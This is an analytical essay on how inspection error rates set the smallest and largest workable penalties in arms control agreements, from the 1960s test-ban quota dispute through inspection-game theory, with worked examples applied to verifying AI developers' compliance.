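# Inspection Errors and the Size of Penalties: What Arms Control Shows and How Far It Applies to AI Audits

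## What inspectors can get wrong and what a penalty has to do

Parties to an arms control agreement use verification to check whether the others are keeping it. Inspectors, seismometers and satellites yield incomplete evidence, so a regime that punishes secret violations will sometimes miss a violator and sometimes punish an innocent party. The right size for the penalty depends on how often each error occurs. Proposals to limit advanced AI raise the same problem, because someone would have to check how developers use their computing power and what their models can do. Arms control offers more than sixty years of experience with this problem, and most of the difficulties had already come up in the test-ban talks of the early 1960s.

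### Seven inspections or three

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958 under an informal moratorium and kept negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva. Underground tests were the obstacle, because seismometers register both explosions and earthquakes as ground motion. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* records an early estimate in which experts thought a dense enough network could identify at least 90 per cent of disturbances of five kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT). They still expected unexplained tremors to lead to as many as 100 demands a year for inspections, in which a foreign team would travel to the site to look for traces of a nuclear explosion.

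According to Time's chronology of the talks, Moscow offered three inspections a year in August 1960, against an American suggestion of 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". Moscow renewed the offer in December 1962, partly because of a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had held two informal conversations with Soviet diplomats without an interpreter, and they apparently came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, corrected the figure and promised to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. Khrushchev replied that inspection was unnecessary and that he had conceded two or three only for the sake of agreement. By April 1963 the West was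 asking for seven inspections and Moscow was offering three, according to a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963).

The United States based its request for seven inspections on figures that Congress heard in March 1963, according to *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), a newsletter report by the Federation of American Scientists. About 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 occurred in the Soviet Union each year. Stations outside the country could definitely identify 20 of them, another 75 gave some sign of being earthquakes, and 75 remained unidentified. The request took into account that remoteness, deep water or secret intelligence would make some of the remainder look less suspicious. At a White House meeting in February, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara,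 had used a figure of about 60 suspicious events a year and judged that six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test, according to the CIA director's notes in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963).

Suppose that one of the 60 suspicious events is a secret test and that inspectors choose sites at random. Seven visits would have a 12 per cent chance of reaching it, and three visits 5 per cent. If five of the 60 are tests, the chance of reaching at least one is 47 per cent with seven visits and 23 per cent with three. Real inspectors would go to the most suspicious events first, and a visit might find nothing even at the right site, so these figures are only rough. But they help to explain why the American position relied on catching a series of tests, on the theory that the Soviets would learn little from anything less.

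The CIA director, John McCone, did not believe it. He thought the Soviets could spread a series of tests over several locations, escape detection and learn something useful. Senator Thomas Dodd, in a letter that FAS reprinted, objected that the administration itself claimed only a probability of detecting a series. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko's argument that Washington's readiness to halve its inspection quota proved the earlier figure had had no foundation.

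Fedorenko was unfair about the seismology, which had improved, but he had found a weakness. Seismologists could supply the figure of 75 unidentified events but not the figure of seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls both numbers political judgements about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept, and the documents support this.

The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections in July 1963. Ten days after the final round of talks opened, the negotiators initialled a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. In August American agencies began preparing higher-yield underground tests.

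### The two errors

Dodd worried about tests that inspectors would miss. Inspectors can also accuse a party that complied, but the debate of the following decades gave this error much less attention. The game theorist Barry O'Neill blamed the vocabulary of officials, who spoke of "detecting" violations as though evidence gave a plain yes or no and the only possible error were to miss a violation. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) cites the scale that the US defence secretary Harold Brown described in 1979. A 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence", 10 to 50 per cent as "low", and under 10 per cent as "very low".

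A scale that scores inspectors only on the violations they catch would give a perfect score to an inspector who always accuses, however weak the evidence. That inspector would also accuse every innocent party, and the treaty would collapse. Any description of a verification system therefore needs at least two numbers. The detection probability, p, is the chance that a party that violates the treaty is found in violation and penalised. The false-accusation probability, q, is the chance that a party that complies is found in violation and penalised.

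| | Found in violation and penalised | Not penalised |
|---|---|---|
| **Party violated** | Correct penalty (p) | Missed violation (1 − p) |
| **Party complied** | False accusation (q) | Correctly left alone (1 − q) |

A single pair of values for p and q describes the system at only one threshold, which is the amount of evidence a government chooses to require before it accuses. A higher threshold means it will accuse fewer innocent parties (a lower q) but also catch fewer guilty ones (a lower p). Plotting every possible threshold, with q on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical, produces what O'Neill calls the identification curve and engineers call the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the government never accuses, to the top right, where it always does.

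A useful system has a curve that bows above the diagonal between those corners. On the diagonal, guilty and innocent parties face the same risk of accusation, so the system does no better than chance. The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence at that threshold is if the party cheated than if it complied. The curve flattens towards the right because inspectors there accept weaker evidence, so each extra violator they catch comes with more false accusations.

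In O'Neill's invented example, an indicator flags 76 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of compliant parties. Assume for now that every accusation leads to a penalty. A nervous government might also accuse half of the parties that the indicator cleared. It would then catch 88 per cent of violators and accuse 55 per cent of compliant parties, using the same equipment. The equipment and procedures determine the curve, and the government chooses a point on it based on how much it fears a missed violation, how much it fears a false accusation, and how likely it thought cheating was to begin with.

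That prior expectation also matters because the share of accusations that are false depends on how many parties cheat, as well as on q. Suppose q is 10 per cent and 50 of 1,000 parties cheat. If the indicator flags 38 of the 50 cheats and 95 of the 950 honest parties, 95 of the 133 accusations, or 71 per cent, are false. Two officials who read the same evidence can reasonably disagree about guilt if they began with different views of the other side. O'Neill adds that cheating also depends on the quality of the inspection, which is the starting point for his game-theoretic model.

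With better information, inspectors can catch more violations at any given rate of false accusations. One of his examples is a treaty that lets inspectors drill for radioactivity wherever seismometers detect a possible explosion. False accusations would fall almost to zero, but inspectors would still miss any test that the seismometers did not flag.

### From alarm to finding to penalty

Drilling is a follow-up step between an alarm, which is a suspicious reading, and a finding, which is the formal judgement that a violation occurred. People often confuse the two in public debate.

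American intelligence sorted alarms in this way for years after 1963, as Shea describes in *Winnowing Wheat from Chaff*. Analysts dismissed events tens of kilometres deep, since nobody can drill that far to place a bomb. They also checked whether the ground first moved outward in every direction, as it does in an explosion, and how strong the surface waves were, since shallow earthquakes produce stronger ones than explosions do. They still could not identify perhaps 20 to 30 events a month of magnitude 3.8 or more. They presumed that those in earthquake zones were earthquakes, and that anything near the Semipalatinsk test site was a nuclear test unless something showed otherwise. So the evidence they needed to call an event a test depended on where it happened. Shea concedes that the Soviets might have got away with some tests in the earthquake zones.

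Errors at each step multiply. Suppose that instruments raise an alarm for 90 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of compliant parties. Follow-up then confirms 80 per cent of the true alarms and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the false ones. Finally, the other parties impose a penalty after three findings in four. The figures are made up, but the arithmetic is general:

- p = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54
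- q = 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.00375, or about one in 270

An instrument with a "90 per cent detection rate" thus leaves a violator with a 46 per cent chance of going unpunished. Follow-up has protected the innocent very well but has missed some violations. Each rate must describe the cases that reach that step, since the odd geology that set off an alarm may also mislead the drillers. The last factor may differ between the two lines, because governments may shield a guilty ally or press a weak case against a rival.

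Sometimes monitors detect an event but cannot establish its cause. In February 2026 the US undersecretary of state Thomas DiNanno said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that this was the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide monitoring network that can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. Eleven days later Floyd (2026) added that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and far below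 the 500-tonne level, but that nobody could establish their cause with confidence from the data alone.

The Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that another American official, Christopher Yeaw, saw "very little possibility" of anything but an explosion and thought that China had muffled it in a cavity. It also reports that the Chinese embassy called the charge unfounded. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possibilities: a test hidden below the network's threshold, a test that the data centre overlooked, or no test.

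The treaty's next steps, as the CTBTO lists them, are consultation and clarification between states, and on-site inspection. But inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, and nine of the 44 ratifications it requires are missing. There has been an alarm and one government's accusation, and there can be no finding, but consequences may still follow. In August 2026 Yeaw said that the suspected tests justified American preparations to resume testing on an "equal basis", according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. So far this is a threat, but if Washington carries it out, China will bear the loss whether or not it tested, and a tally of formal findings will not include the case. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* that by October Washington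 was also pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Visits that covered test sites might supply some of the missing follow-up.

### Penalties between states, and what they can drive away

A great power can't be fined as a company can, but a state that others judge to be in violation may lose trade, technology, standing, or the restraint of its rivals. The Soviet Union lost American restraint when the nuclear testing moratorium ended in 1961. It announced on 30 August that it was testing again, and on 5 September, after three Soviet tests, Kennedy ordered American underground testing to resume. Moscow had evidently decided that it could bear this loss. The American response also had a drawback for the West, as Macmillan worried that renewed testing would damage the disarmament effort. Milder penalties are possible, and for an AI agreement Daley suggests steps such as closer inspection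 or the suspension of reciprocal market access. The penalty, F, is everything that a party loses through a finding, expressed in one unit of value.

An honest party also has to consider F, because q is never quite zero. If the risk looks too large, a state can refuse to join, leave, or accept only a weaker agreement. States have done all three. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), nine states whose ratification the 1996 treaty requires have not ratified it, and Russia has revoked its ratification. The 1963 treaty was a weaker agreement, and the American side gave up a clause on peaceful explosions to secure a right of withdrawal.

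None of this proves that fear of wrongful punishment kept anyone out. The recorded Soviet objection in 1963 was to espionage, and exposure to it is a burden on an honest party whenever inspectors arrive, even if nobody accuses that party of anything. This burden reduces the membership surplus, S, which is how much better off an honest member is inside than outside, before subtracting any wrongful penalty. Inspections can also help the inspected party by showing that a suspicious event was only an earthquake. Khrushchev's quota of three inspections would have left more Soviet earthquakes under suspicion than Kennedy's quota of seven.

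The penalty therefore has to be large enough, given p and q, to deter secret cheating, and small enough, given q, that honest parties stay. Do real inspectorates have error rates that allow such a penalty, and would governments impose it? If so, can we learn anything from those rates about audits of AI chips and AI models?

The evidence comes mainly from five groups of agreements:

- **Nuclear safeguards.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.
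- **Test bans.** The 1963 treaty left underground tests alone, a US-Soviet treaty of 1974 capped their size, and the 1996 treaty, still not in force, bans all nuclear explosions.
- **Missile treaties.** Washington and Moscow limited or abolished classes of missiles in a line of agreements from 1972 to New START, which expired on 5 February 2026.
- **Chemical weapons.** The convention of 1993 bans them, sends inspectors to declared sites and lets any member request a challenge inspection of another.
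- **Biological weapons.** The convention of 1972 bans them but has no standing inspectorate, in part because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon.

Daley places the large computing clusters that train AI models between missile silos and fermenters. The clusters are as conspicuous as heavy industry, but the same chips can be used for both permitted and prohibited work.

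## How error rates set the lowest and highest workable penalty

A government or company deciding about an agreement can join and comply, join and cheat in secret, or stay out. The penalty should make joining and complying the best choice, and a little algebra gives the smallest and largest penalties that do this.

### The floor and the ceiling

Measure everything in one unit of value, and let a party that stays out receive zero. An honest member receives the membership surplus, S, but runs a risk q of suffering the penalty F by mistake. A secret cheat also receives S, plus the net gain from violation, G. This is what cheating brings, including the compliance costs that the cheat saves, less the cost of hiding it. The cheat runs a risk p of suffering the penalty. The average payoffs are:

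- Join and comply: S − qF
- Join and cheat: S + G − pF
- Stay out: 0

Complying pays better than cheating if S − qF is greater than S + G − pF. S cancels, because the cheat enjoys the same benefits of membership, and the condition becomes

F > G/(p − q)

This penalty floor would be G/p, the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught, if inspectors never accused the innocent. False accusations raise the floor because a party that may be penalized even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. If inspectors accuse innocent parties as often as guilty ones, p − q is zero and no penalty deters anyone.

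Complying pays better than staying out if S − qF is greater than zero, or

F < S/q

This is the penalty ceiling. Above it, the risk of a wrongful penalty outweighs everything that an honest party gains by joining.

A workable penalty exists only if the floor is below the ceiling, so G/(p − q) must be less than S/q. Multiplying out gives Gq < S(p − q), and dividing by Sq gives

p/q > 1 + G/S

This condition does not depend on the size of the penalty. Whether any penalty can work depends on how many times more often inspectors penalise a violator than an innocent party, and on how the gain from cheating compares with the gain from membership. If the two gains are equal, inspectors must penalise violators more than twice as often as innocent parties. If cheating is worth nine times as much as membership, they must penalise violators more than ten times as often.

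When the condition fails, no penalty, however large, makes a party comply. A cheating party's average payoff is zero at F = (S + G)/p, which then lies above the ceiling and below the floor. The party joins and cheats if the penalty is smaller than this, and stays out if it is larger.

### An example with AI developers

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum applies both conditions to developers of advanced AI. Its author says they have no formal training in game theory and chose the inputs as illustrations, not as estimates of what real developers stand to gain or lose. The algebra is sound, though, and the numbers are easy to work with.

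In the example, membership is worth 0.48 to a developer (the unit could be billions of euros) and compliance costs 0.20, so S is 0.28. Cheating brings an extra 0.35 and saves the compliance cost of 0.20, while hiding it costs 0.10, so G is 0.45. A cheat has a 50 per cent chance of a penalty and an honest developer a 6 per cent chance. The bounds are:

- Floor: 0.45/(0.50 − 0.06) = 1.02
- Ceiling: 0.28/0.06 = 4.67

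The ratio p/q is 8.3, well above the 2.6 needed for a workable penalty to exist. The post singles out a penalty of 1.46, at which complying is better than either cheating or staying out by 0.19.

In this model, membership becomes more valuable as coverage grows. Coverage is the share of relevant AI capacity that is inside the agreement and credibly verified, and the example assumes it is 60 per cent. At 30 per cent, S falls to 0.04 and the ceiling falls to 0.67, which is below the floor, so no penalty works. A workable penalty exists again once coverage reaches about 33 per cent. An agreement that starts with few members may therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with its inspectors.

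The post probably overstates how much growth helps, because it fixes the payoff from staying out at zero no matter how many others join. An outsider may benefit from the members' restraint, and a secret cheat may gain a longer lead when its rivals hold back. If so, wider coverage would also reduce S or increase G.

### Origins in the economics of law

Economists worked out most of this for fines and prison sentences. The modern literature begins with Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. It assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in other ways. Expected utility here is an average over punishment, with probability p, and escape, with probability 1 − p. For someone who cares only about average gains and losses, a penalty F counts as a loss of pF, so deterring him from an offence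 that gains him G takes a penalty of more than G/p.

Becker concluded from this that a government could save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more, because police and courts cost money while a fine only moves it from one person to another. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) extend the argument in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, concluding that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the best fine takes everything they own.

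The equivalent in arms control would be rare inspections backed by ruinous penalties, which would have appealed to a Soviet government worried about spies. False accusations alone do not rule out this approach. If halving the number of visits in the forum post's example halved both p and q, the lowest and highest workable penalties would both double, to 2.05 and 9.33. There would still be a workable range, but the other parties would have to be willing to impose twice the penalty. Becker noted that juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe, and governments may likewise demand more proof before they impose a heavy penalty.

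Becker's model had no wrongful convictions. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) trace their inclusion to a 1970 paper by Harris and credit Ivan Png with explicitly modelling both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals in 1986. In Polinsky and Shavell's version, the authorities first detect a person with some probability and then judge the case, sometimes wrongly. The person offends if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the detection probability and by one minus the sum of the two error rates. The product of the detection probability and that last term equals p − q, so this is the same penalty floor in different notation.

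It follows that a missed violation and a false accusation damage deterrence equally. In the forum post's example, the floor rises from 1.02 to 1.15 whether p falls by five percentage points or q rises by five. The ceiling depends only on q, so the fall in p leaves it at 4.67, while the rise in q cuts it to 2.55. For an agreement that parties can refuse to join, an increase in the rate of false accusations is therefore more damaging than an equal increase in the rate of missed violations.

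The economist Henrik Lando objected, as Rizzolli and Stanca report, that false convictions do not weaken deterrence when the mistake is about who committed a real crime. Suppose someone sets off a nuclear explosion at sea and investigators may blame the wrong country. A country runs this risk whether or not it is testing elsewhere, so the risk adds roughly the same amount to p and q and leaves the floor almost unchanged. The risk still lowers the ceiling, since a country might avoid it by staying out of the agreement.

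Png also considered people's decision whether to take part. Errors weaken deterrence, and restoring it requires a higher fine, which discourages people from taking part, including those who would obey the rules. His remedy, as Polinsky and Shavell describe it, is a subsidy for taking part. In the forum post's example, an extra benefit of 0.10 for every member would raise the ceiling from 4.67 to 6.33. The floor would not move, because cheats would receive the benefit too. Compensation for wrongly accused members would be better targeted, but only if someone eventually established their innocence.

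### Why stricter proof raises the floor

The forum post changes one input at a time. When it halves q from 6 to 3 per cent and keeps p at 50 per cent, complying becomes more attractive relative to both cheating and staying out. Better instruments could lower q without lowering p, but a government that simply demanded more evidence would also catch fewer violators.

The identification curve shows how much this matters. Suppose that inspection scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero for compliant parties and on a higher value for violators. For a threshold to catch half of violators (p) and accuse 6 per cent of compliant parties (q), the two centres must be about 1.55 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold until q is 3 per cent then reduces p to 37 per cent. With the penalty at 1.46, the advantage of complying over cheating shrinks from 0.19 to 0.05, whereas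 in the post it grows to 0.24.

This example assumes somewhat better inspectors, whose two distributions lie two standard deviations apart, and keeps the post's values for G and S. The government chooses a threshold and accuses any party whose score exceeds it.

| Chance of accusing an innocent party (q) | Chance of catching a violator (p) | p/q | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 13 | 0.76 | 5.6 |
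| 0.01 | 0.37 | 37 | 1.24 | 28 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 138 | 3.29 | 280 |

Cutting false accusations from one in 20 to one in 1,000 multiplies the highest workable penalty by 50 and the lowest by a little more than four. On the algebra alone, the strictest standard looks best because it leaves by far the widest range of penalties.

Most of that choice is useless if nobody will impose a penalty of 100 or 200. The enforcement cap is the heaviest penalty that the other parties would impose. In domestic law, the offender's wealth similarly limits the fine, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that a fine limited in this way may deter too little. Between states, the limit is more likely to come from the cost of sanctions to those who impose them, or from their fear of a wider conflict.

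If the cap is 2, the workable penalties run from 0.76 to 2 at q = 0.05 and from 1.24 to 2 at q = 0.01. No penalty works at q = 0.001, since deterrence would require 3.29. The strictest standard that still works produces about three false accusations per 1,000 innocent parties. With a cap of 1, even q = 0.01 is too strict, and the government would have to accept more false accusations to deter anyone.

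Accepting weaker evidence lowers the floor only up to a point. The floor is lowest where p − q is largest, which on this curve is at the threshold halfway between the two centres. There the inspectors catch 84 per cent of violators and accuse 16 per cent of innocent parties, and the workable penalties run from 0.66 to 1.76. Below that threshold, the false accusation rate q rises faster than the detection rate p, so the floor rises while the ceiling continues to fall. They meet when q is about 36 per cent.

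Better instruments lower the floor without lowering the ceiling. If the centres were three standard deviations apart, inspectors who accused one innocent party in 1,000 would catch 46 per cent of violators instead of 14 per cent. The floor would drop from 3.29 to 0.97, and the ceiling would stay at 280. If an agreement's members are unwilling to punish heavily, better instruments may help more than any refinement of the penalty.

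All these figures depend on the bell curves. A threshold set to allow one false accusation in 1,000 depends on the far tail of the curve, where odd but innocent cases may be much more common than a bell curve predicts. An inspectorate would need a great many compliant cases to check such a rate directly.

### Many inspections, one member

An honest member cares about its risk over the whole period that S covers, which may include many inspections. Suppose each inspection has a 1 per cent chance of producing a false accusation and a member receives 18 inspections in a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation that year is 1 − 0.99^18, or about 16.5 per cent. With S at 0.28 for the year, and one penalty however many accusations there are, the ceiling falls from 28 to 1.7.

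The chance of catching a violator also accumulates over the year, but how much depends on how many visits the violation is visible on. On the two-standard-deviation curve, an inspection with a 1 per cent false-accusation rate has a 37 per cent chance of catching a visible violation. If the violation is visible on all 18 visits, the violator is almost certain to be caught during the year. If it is visible on only one, the violator's total risk of being accused is 47 per cent, including the chance of a mistaken accusation on one of the other visits. The floor is then 1.47, which leaves a very narrow range below the ceiling of 1.69.

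A government could protect honest members by holding the false-accusation rate for the whole year to 1 per cent. Inspectors could then accuse only about one innocent party in 1,800 at each inspection, and their chance of catching a violation at each one would drop to 10 per cent. That is still enough against a violation visible throughout the year, which they would have an 86 per cent chance of catching. Against a violation visible only once, p would be about 11 per cent and the floor would rise to 4.4.

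Independence between errors is a strong assumption, because the same unusual rock or badly kept records may mislead inspectors on every visit. The yearly risk would then stay closer to 1 per cent for most members and be much higher for a few, and repeated visits would add less to detection. Follow-up can also stop the risk from building up, because 18 visits may produce several false alarms but no false finding. In the ceiling, q should be the yearly chance of a finding that leads to a penalty, and the error rate per inspection is a poor substitute.

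### Parties that do not simply weigh averages

The bounds assume that parties are indifferent to risk, so that a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 is as bad as a certain loss of 1. Many parties would pay more than 1 to avoid the gamble. Polinsky and Shavell argue that this is a reason for lower fines when courts make mistakes, especially because everyone who obeys the law bears the risk of a wrongful fine, and these people often far outnumber those who break it.

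Risk aversion can narrow the range of workable penalties by lowering the ceiling. Suppose a party has wealth of 10 in the forum post's units and logarithmic utility, a standard way of representing someone to whom each further loss matters more. With q at 5 per cent and p at 64 per cent, the ceiling falls from 5.6 to about 4.4, while the floor stays at about 0.76. Rizzolli and Stanca show that risk aversion also makes a false conviction weaken deterrence more than a wrongful acquittal does, whereas without it the two errors weaken deterrence equally.

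Some parties may prefer risk. Becker inferred this about criminals from the common observation that a greater chance of conviction deters them more than a proportionally harsher sentence. Estimates for seven American felonies usually showed the same pattern. This is weak evidence about governments or AI companies, but a leader who expects to lose a race anyway might well gamble on escaping detection. For such a party, the lowest workable penalty is above G/(p − q), and rare but severe penalties are a bad choice.

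Polinsky and Shavell note that the relevant probabilities are the ones the party believes. Suppose inspectors have a true p of 37 per cent and a true q of 1 per cent, but a member thinks it could hide well enough to reduce p to 20 per cent and fears a false-accusation rate of 3 per cent. For that member, the floor rises from 1.24 to 2.65 and the ceiling falls from 28 to 9.3. Secrecy about inspection methods may make evasion harder, but it can also leave members with beliefs like these.

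### Gains that nobody else can observe

Calculating the floor requires knowing G. The party itself may have only a rough idea of it, and everyone else has to guess. Both G and S will also differ between parties and change over time. A single penalty for all members must be high enough to deter the party with the most to gain by cheating and low enough that the party with the least to gain by joining still joins.

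Suppose the most tempted party in the example has a G of 1.8, four times the original figure, and the most reluctant one has an S of 0.07, a quarter of the original. The ratio p/q must now exceed 27. At q = 0.05 the floor is 3.1 and the ceiling is 1.4, so no common penalty works. At q = 0.01 the penalty can lie between 5.0 and 7, and at q = 0.001 between 13 and 70. The agreement therefore needs a strict standard of proof and members who are prepared to impose a penalty of at least 5. Alternatively, it could offer reluctant parties more for joining or do without them.

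The economics of law partly avoids this problem because it has a different aim. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the ideal fine equals the harm divided by the probability of paying it. A factory that gains more from polluting than its neighbours lose will then pollute and pay, which the model counts as a good result. The government needs to know only the harm. Arms control agreements seldom allow a member to commit a violation in exchange for paying a penalty, so their penalties have to exceed the gain. A penalty based on harm would still deter violations if the harm to others were reliably larger than the violator's gain. But if a violation threatened a great many lives, such a penalty would exceed any plausible enforcement cap.

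### Small breaches and large ones

The analysis so far covers only one kind of violation, with one value of G. Real violations range from a late declaration to a hidden weapons programme, and a government that struggles to deter the worst may be tempted to threaten the same heavy penalty for all of them.

With the forum post's p of 50 per cent and q of 6 per cent, a uniform penalty can deter a small breach but not a large one. In this example, the other parties would impose a penalty of at most 2.5, and a developer under pressure could gain 0.80 from a small breach or 1.20 from a large one. If both breaches carry the maximum penalty, the expected penalty for either is 1.25, so the developer would lose 0.45 on average from the small breach and 0.05 from the large one. It would lose 0.15 on average by complying, because it might be falsely accused. The developer therefore commits the large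 breach.

If the agreement cuts the penalty for the small breach to 1.5, that breach carries an expected penalty of 0.75 and leaves the developer an average gain of 0.05. The developer now prefers it to the large breach and to complying. Economists call this marginal deterrence, a term that Polinsky and Shavell trace to George Stigler. Unless the expected penalty rises by more than the gain as the breach grows, a party that has decided to cheat has no reason to keep the breach small. The same is true of a party that has breached the agreement by accident and must decide whether to return to compliance.

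Under the lighter penalty for small breaches, a developer that could gain 0.80 from a small breach and had no opportunity for a large one would cheat, whereas it would have complied under the uniform penalty. Polinsky and Shavell find that accepting some additional minor offences can still be worthwhile when the penalty for the major offence has already reached its limit. How far to reduce the penalty for small breaches depends on how much more harm a large breach does. If two small breaches do as much damage as a large one, reducing it achieves little.

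Graduated penalties also help honest members if most mistaken findings concern minor breaches near the legal limit. An honest member's expected loss is then the probability of a false accusation for each type of breach times the penalty for that breach, added up across all types. This total must stay below S, so reducing the penalty where false accusations are most common allows a heavier one where they are rare.

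Inspectors can also create marginal deterrence by looking harder for large breaches than for small ones. Becker quotes Bentham's rule that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". He replies that this holds when the chance of conviction is fixed, but that when a government can choose both the chance of conviction and the punishment, more damaging offences often deserve an increase in both.

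A large breach may be easier to detect than a small one, since a big hidden factory leaves more traces. If so, the small breach has the lower p, and deterring it completely could require a heavier penalty than deterring the large one. An agreement that scales penalties to the size of the breach may therefore have to tolerate some small violations, unless its inspectors can find those too.

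## How the result changes when both sides anticipate each other

The penalty floor and ceiling are calculated from fixed error rates. But governments choose how often to inspect and how much evidence to require, partly based on how likely they think cheating is. If a heavy penalty deters everyone from cheating, inspections start to look like a waste of money and accusations like mistakes. A party that foresees this may cheat. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector and an inspected party each choose the best response to what they expect the other to do.

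### A small inspection game

Suppose that a member of an agreement could gain 1 from a violation and that the penalty is 4. The inspector can visit or stay away. A visit always uncovers any violation and never leads to a false accusation, but the inspector loses 1 by making it. The inspector also loses 10 if a violation is missed, or 5 if a visit uncovers it.

| | Party complies | Party violates |
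|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | Inspector −1, party 0 | Inspector −6, party −3 |
| **Inspector stays away** | Inspector 0, party 0 | Inspector −10, party +1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the party complies, which makes the visits wasteful. If the inspector never visits, the party violates, which makes visits worthwhile. The stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random and neither can do better by changing its own probabilities. The party is indifferent between complying and violating when the visit rate multiplied by 4 equals its gain of 1, so the inspector visits 25 per cent of the time. The inspector is indifferent between visiting and staying away when the party violates 20 per cent of the time, since a visit costs 1 and saves 5 if it finds a violation.

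If the penalty doubled to 8 and the inspector kept visiting 25 per cent of the time, the party would lose by violating and would stop. The inspector could then save money by cutting visits until the rate reached 12.5 per cent, where violating is again no worse for the party than complying. The violation rate is still 20 per cent, because the inspector's payoffs don't depend on the penalty. The inspector spends less on visits but misses 17.5 violations in every 100 opportunities, up from 15, and is on average no better off.

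The penalty does have to exceed 1, or the party would violate even if it expected a visit every time. Once the penalty passes that level, the violation rate drops from 100 to 20 per cent, and raising the penalty more does not reduce the rate further. Cutting the cost of a visit to 0.5 would lower the rate to 10 per cent.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites a 1989 model by George Tsebelis in which police who cannot commit to working hard sometimes shirk, and citizens sometimes break the law. The economist Roland Kirstein found the same for doping in sport when the enforcer's evidence is imperfect. In his model, heavier punishment does not increase compliance, and complete deterrence is impossible.

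False accusations can produce this result even if visits cost nothing. In *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), an arms inspector decides whether to verify, knowing that verification may lead to a false accusation that hurts both sides. In equilibrium the party violates with probability

1/(1 + k × p/q)

where k is the inspector's benefit from catching a violation instead of missing it, divided by the inspector's loss from a false accusation. With p at 50 per cent, q at 6 per cent and k equal to 1, the party violates 11 per cent of the time. Halving q reduces this to 6 per cent. The violator's penalty does not enter the formula, provided that it is heavy enough to deter a party that is certain of being inspected. The ratio p/q, which decides whether any workable penalty exists, thus also determines how much cheating remains.

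Avenhaus's model of ticket inspections on Munich's trains and buses behaves differently, because the fines fund the inspections. If a ticket costs 3, the fine is 60 and each check costs 1.50, the operator checks 5 per cent of passengers and 2.5 per cent travel without paying. Doubling the fine halves both percentages, since each fare dodger caught now brings in twice as much. In equilibrium, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half of it, which would mean that inspectors found half as many dodgers as the model predicts. Avenhaus suspects that regular dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

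A government that profits from a rival's punishment resembles the ticket inspector, while one that suffers from its own sanctions is in the opposite position. If doubling the penalty in the small game also raised the inspector's loss from a detected violation from 5 to 7, a visit would save only 3 and the violation rate would rise to 33 per cent.

### Announcing the inspections in advance

The inspector in the small game does badly because the party knows that visits will stop when they seem pointless. If the inspector instead commits publicly and irrevocably to visiting 26 per cent of the time, the party expects to lose slightly more than it gains by violating, so it complies. The inspector's average loss falls from 2 to 0.26.

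A heavier penalty is useful here because, with a penalty of 8, a visit rate of 13 per cent is enough. Becker's argument for replacing costly policing with large fines therefore depends on authorities continuing to inspect even when they find nothing.

In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) use the term "inspector leadership" for the case where the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. Michael Maschler introduced the idea in 1966. O'Neill recounts that Maschler, Harold Kuhn and Melvin Dresher had begun studying inspection quotas because test-ban talks were deadlocked over whether to allow seven inspections or three. Under a quota, each inspection of a suspicious event leaves fewer inspections to deter later violations.

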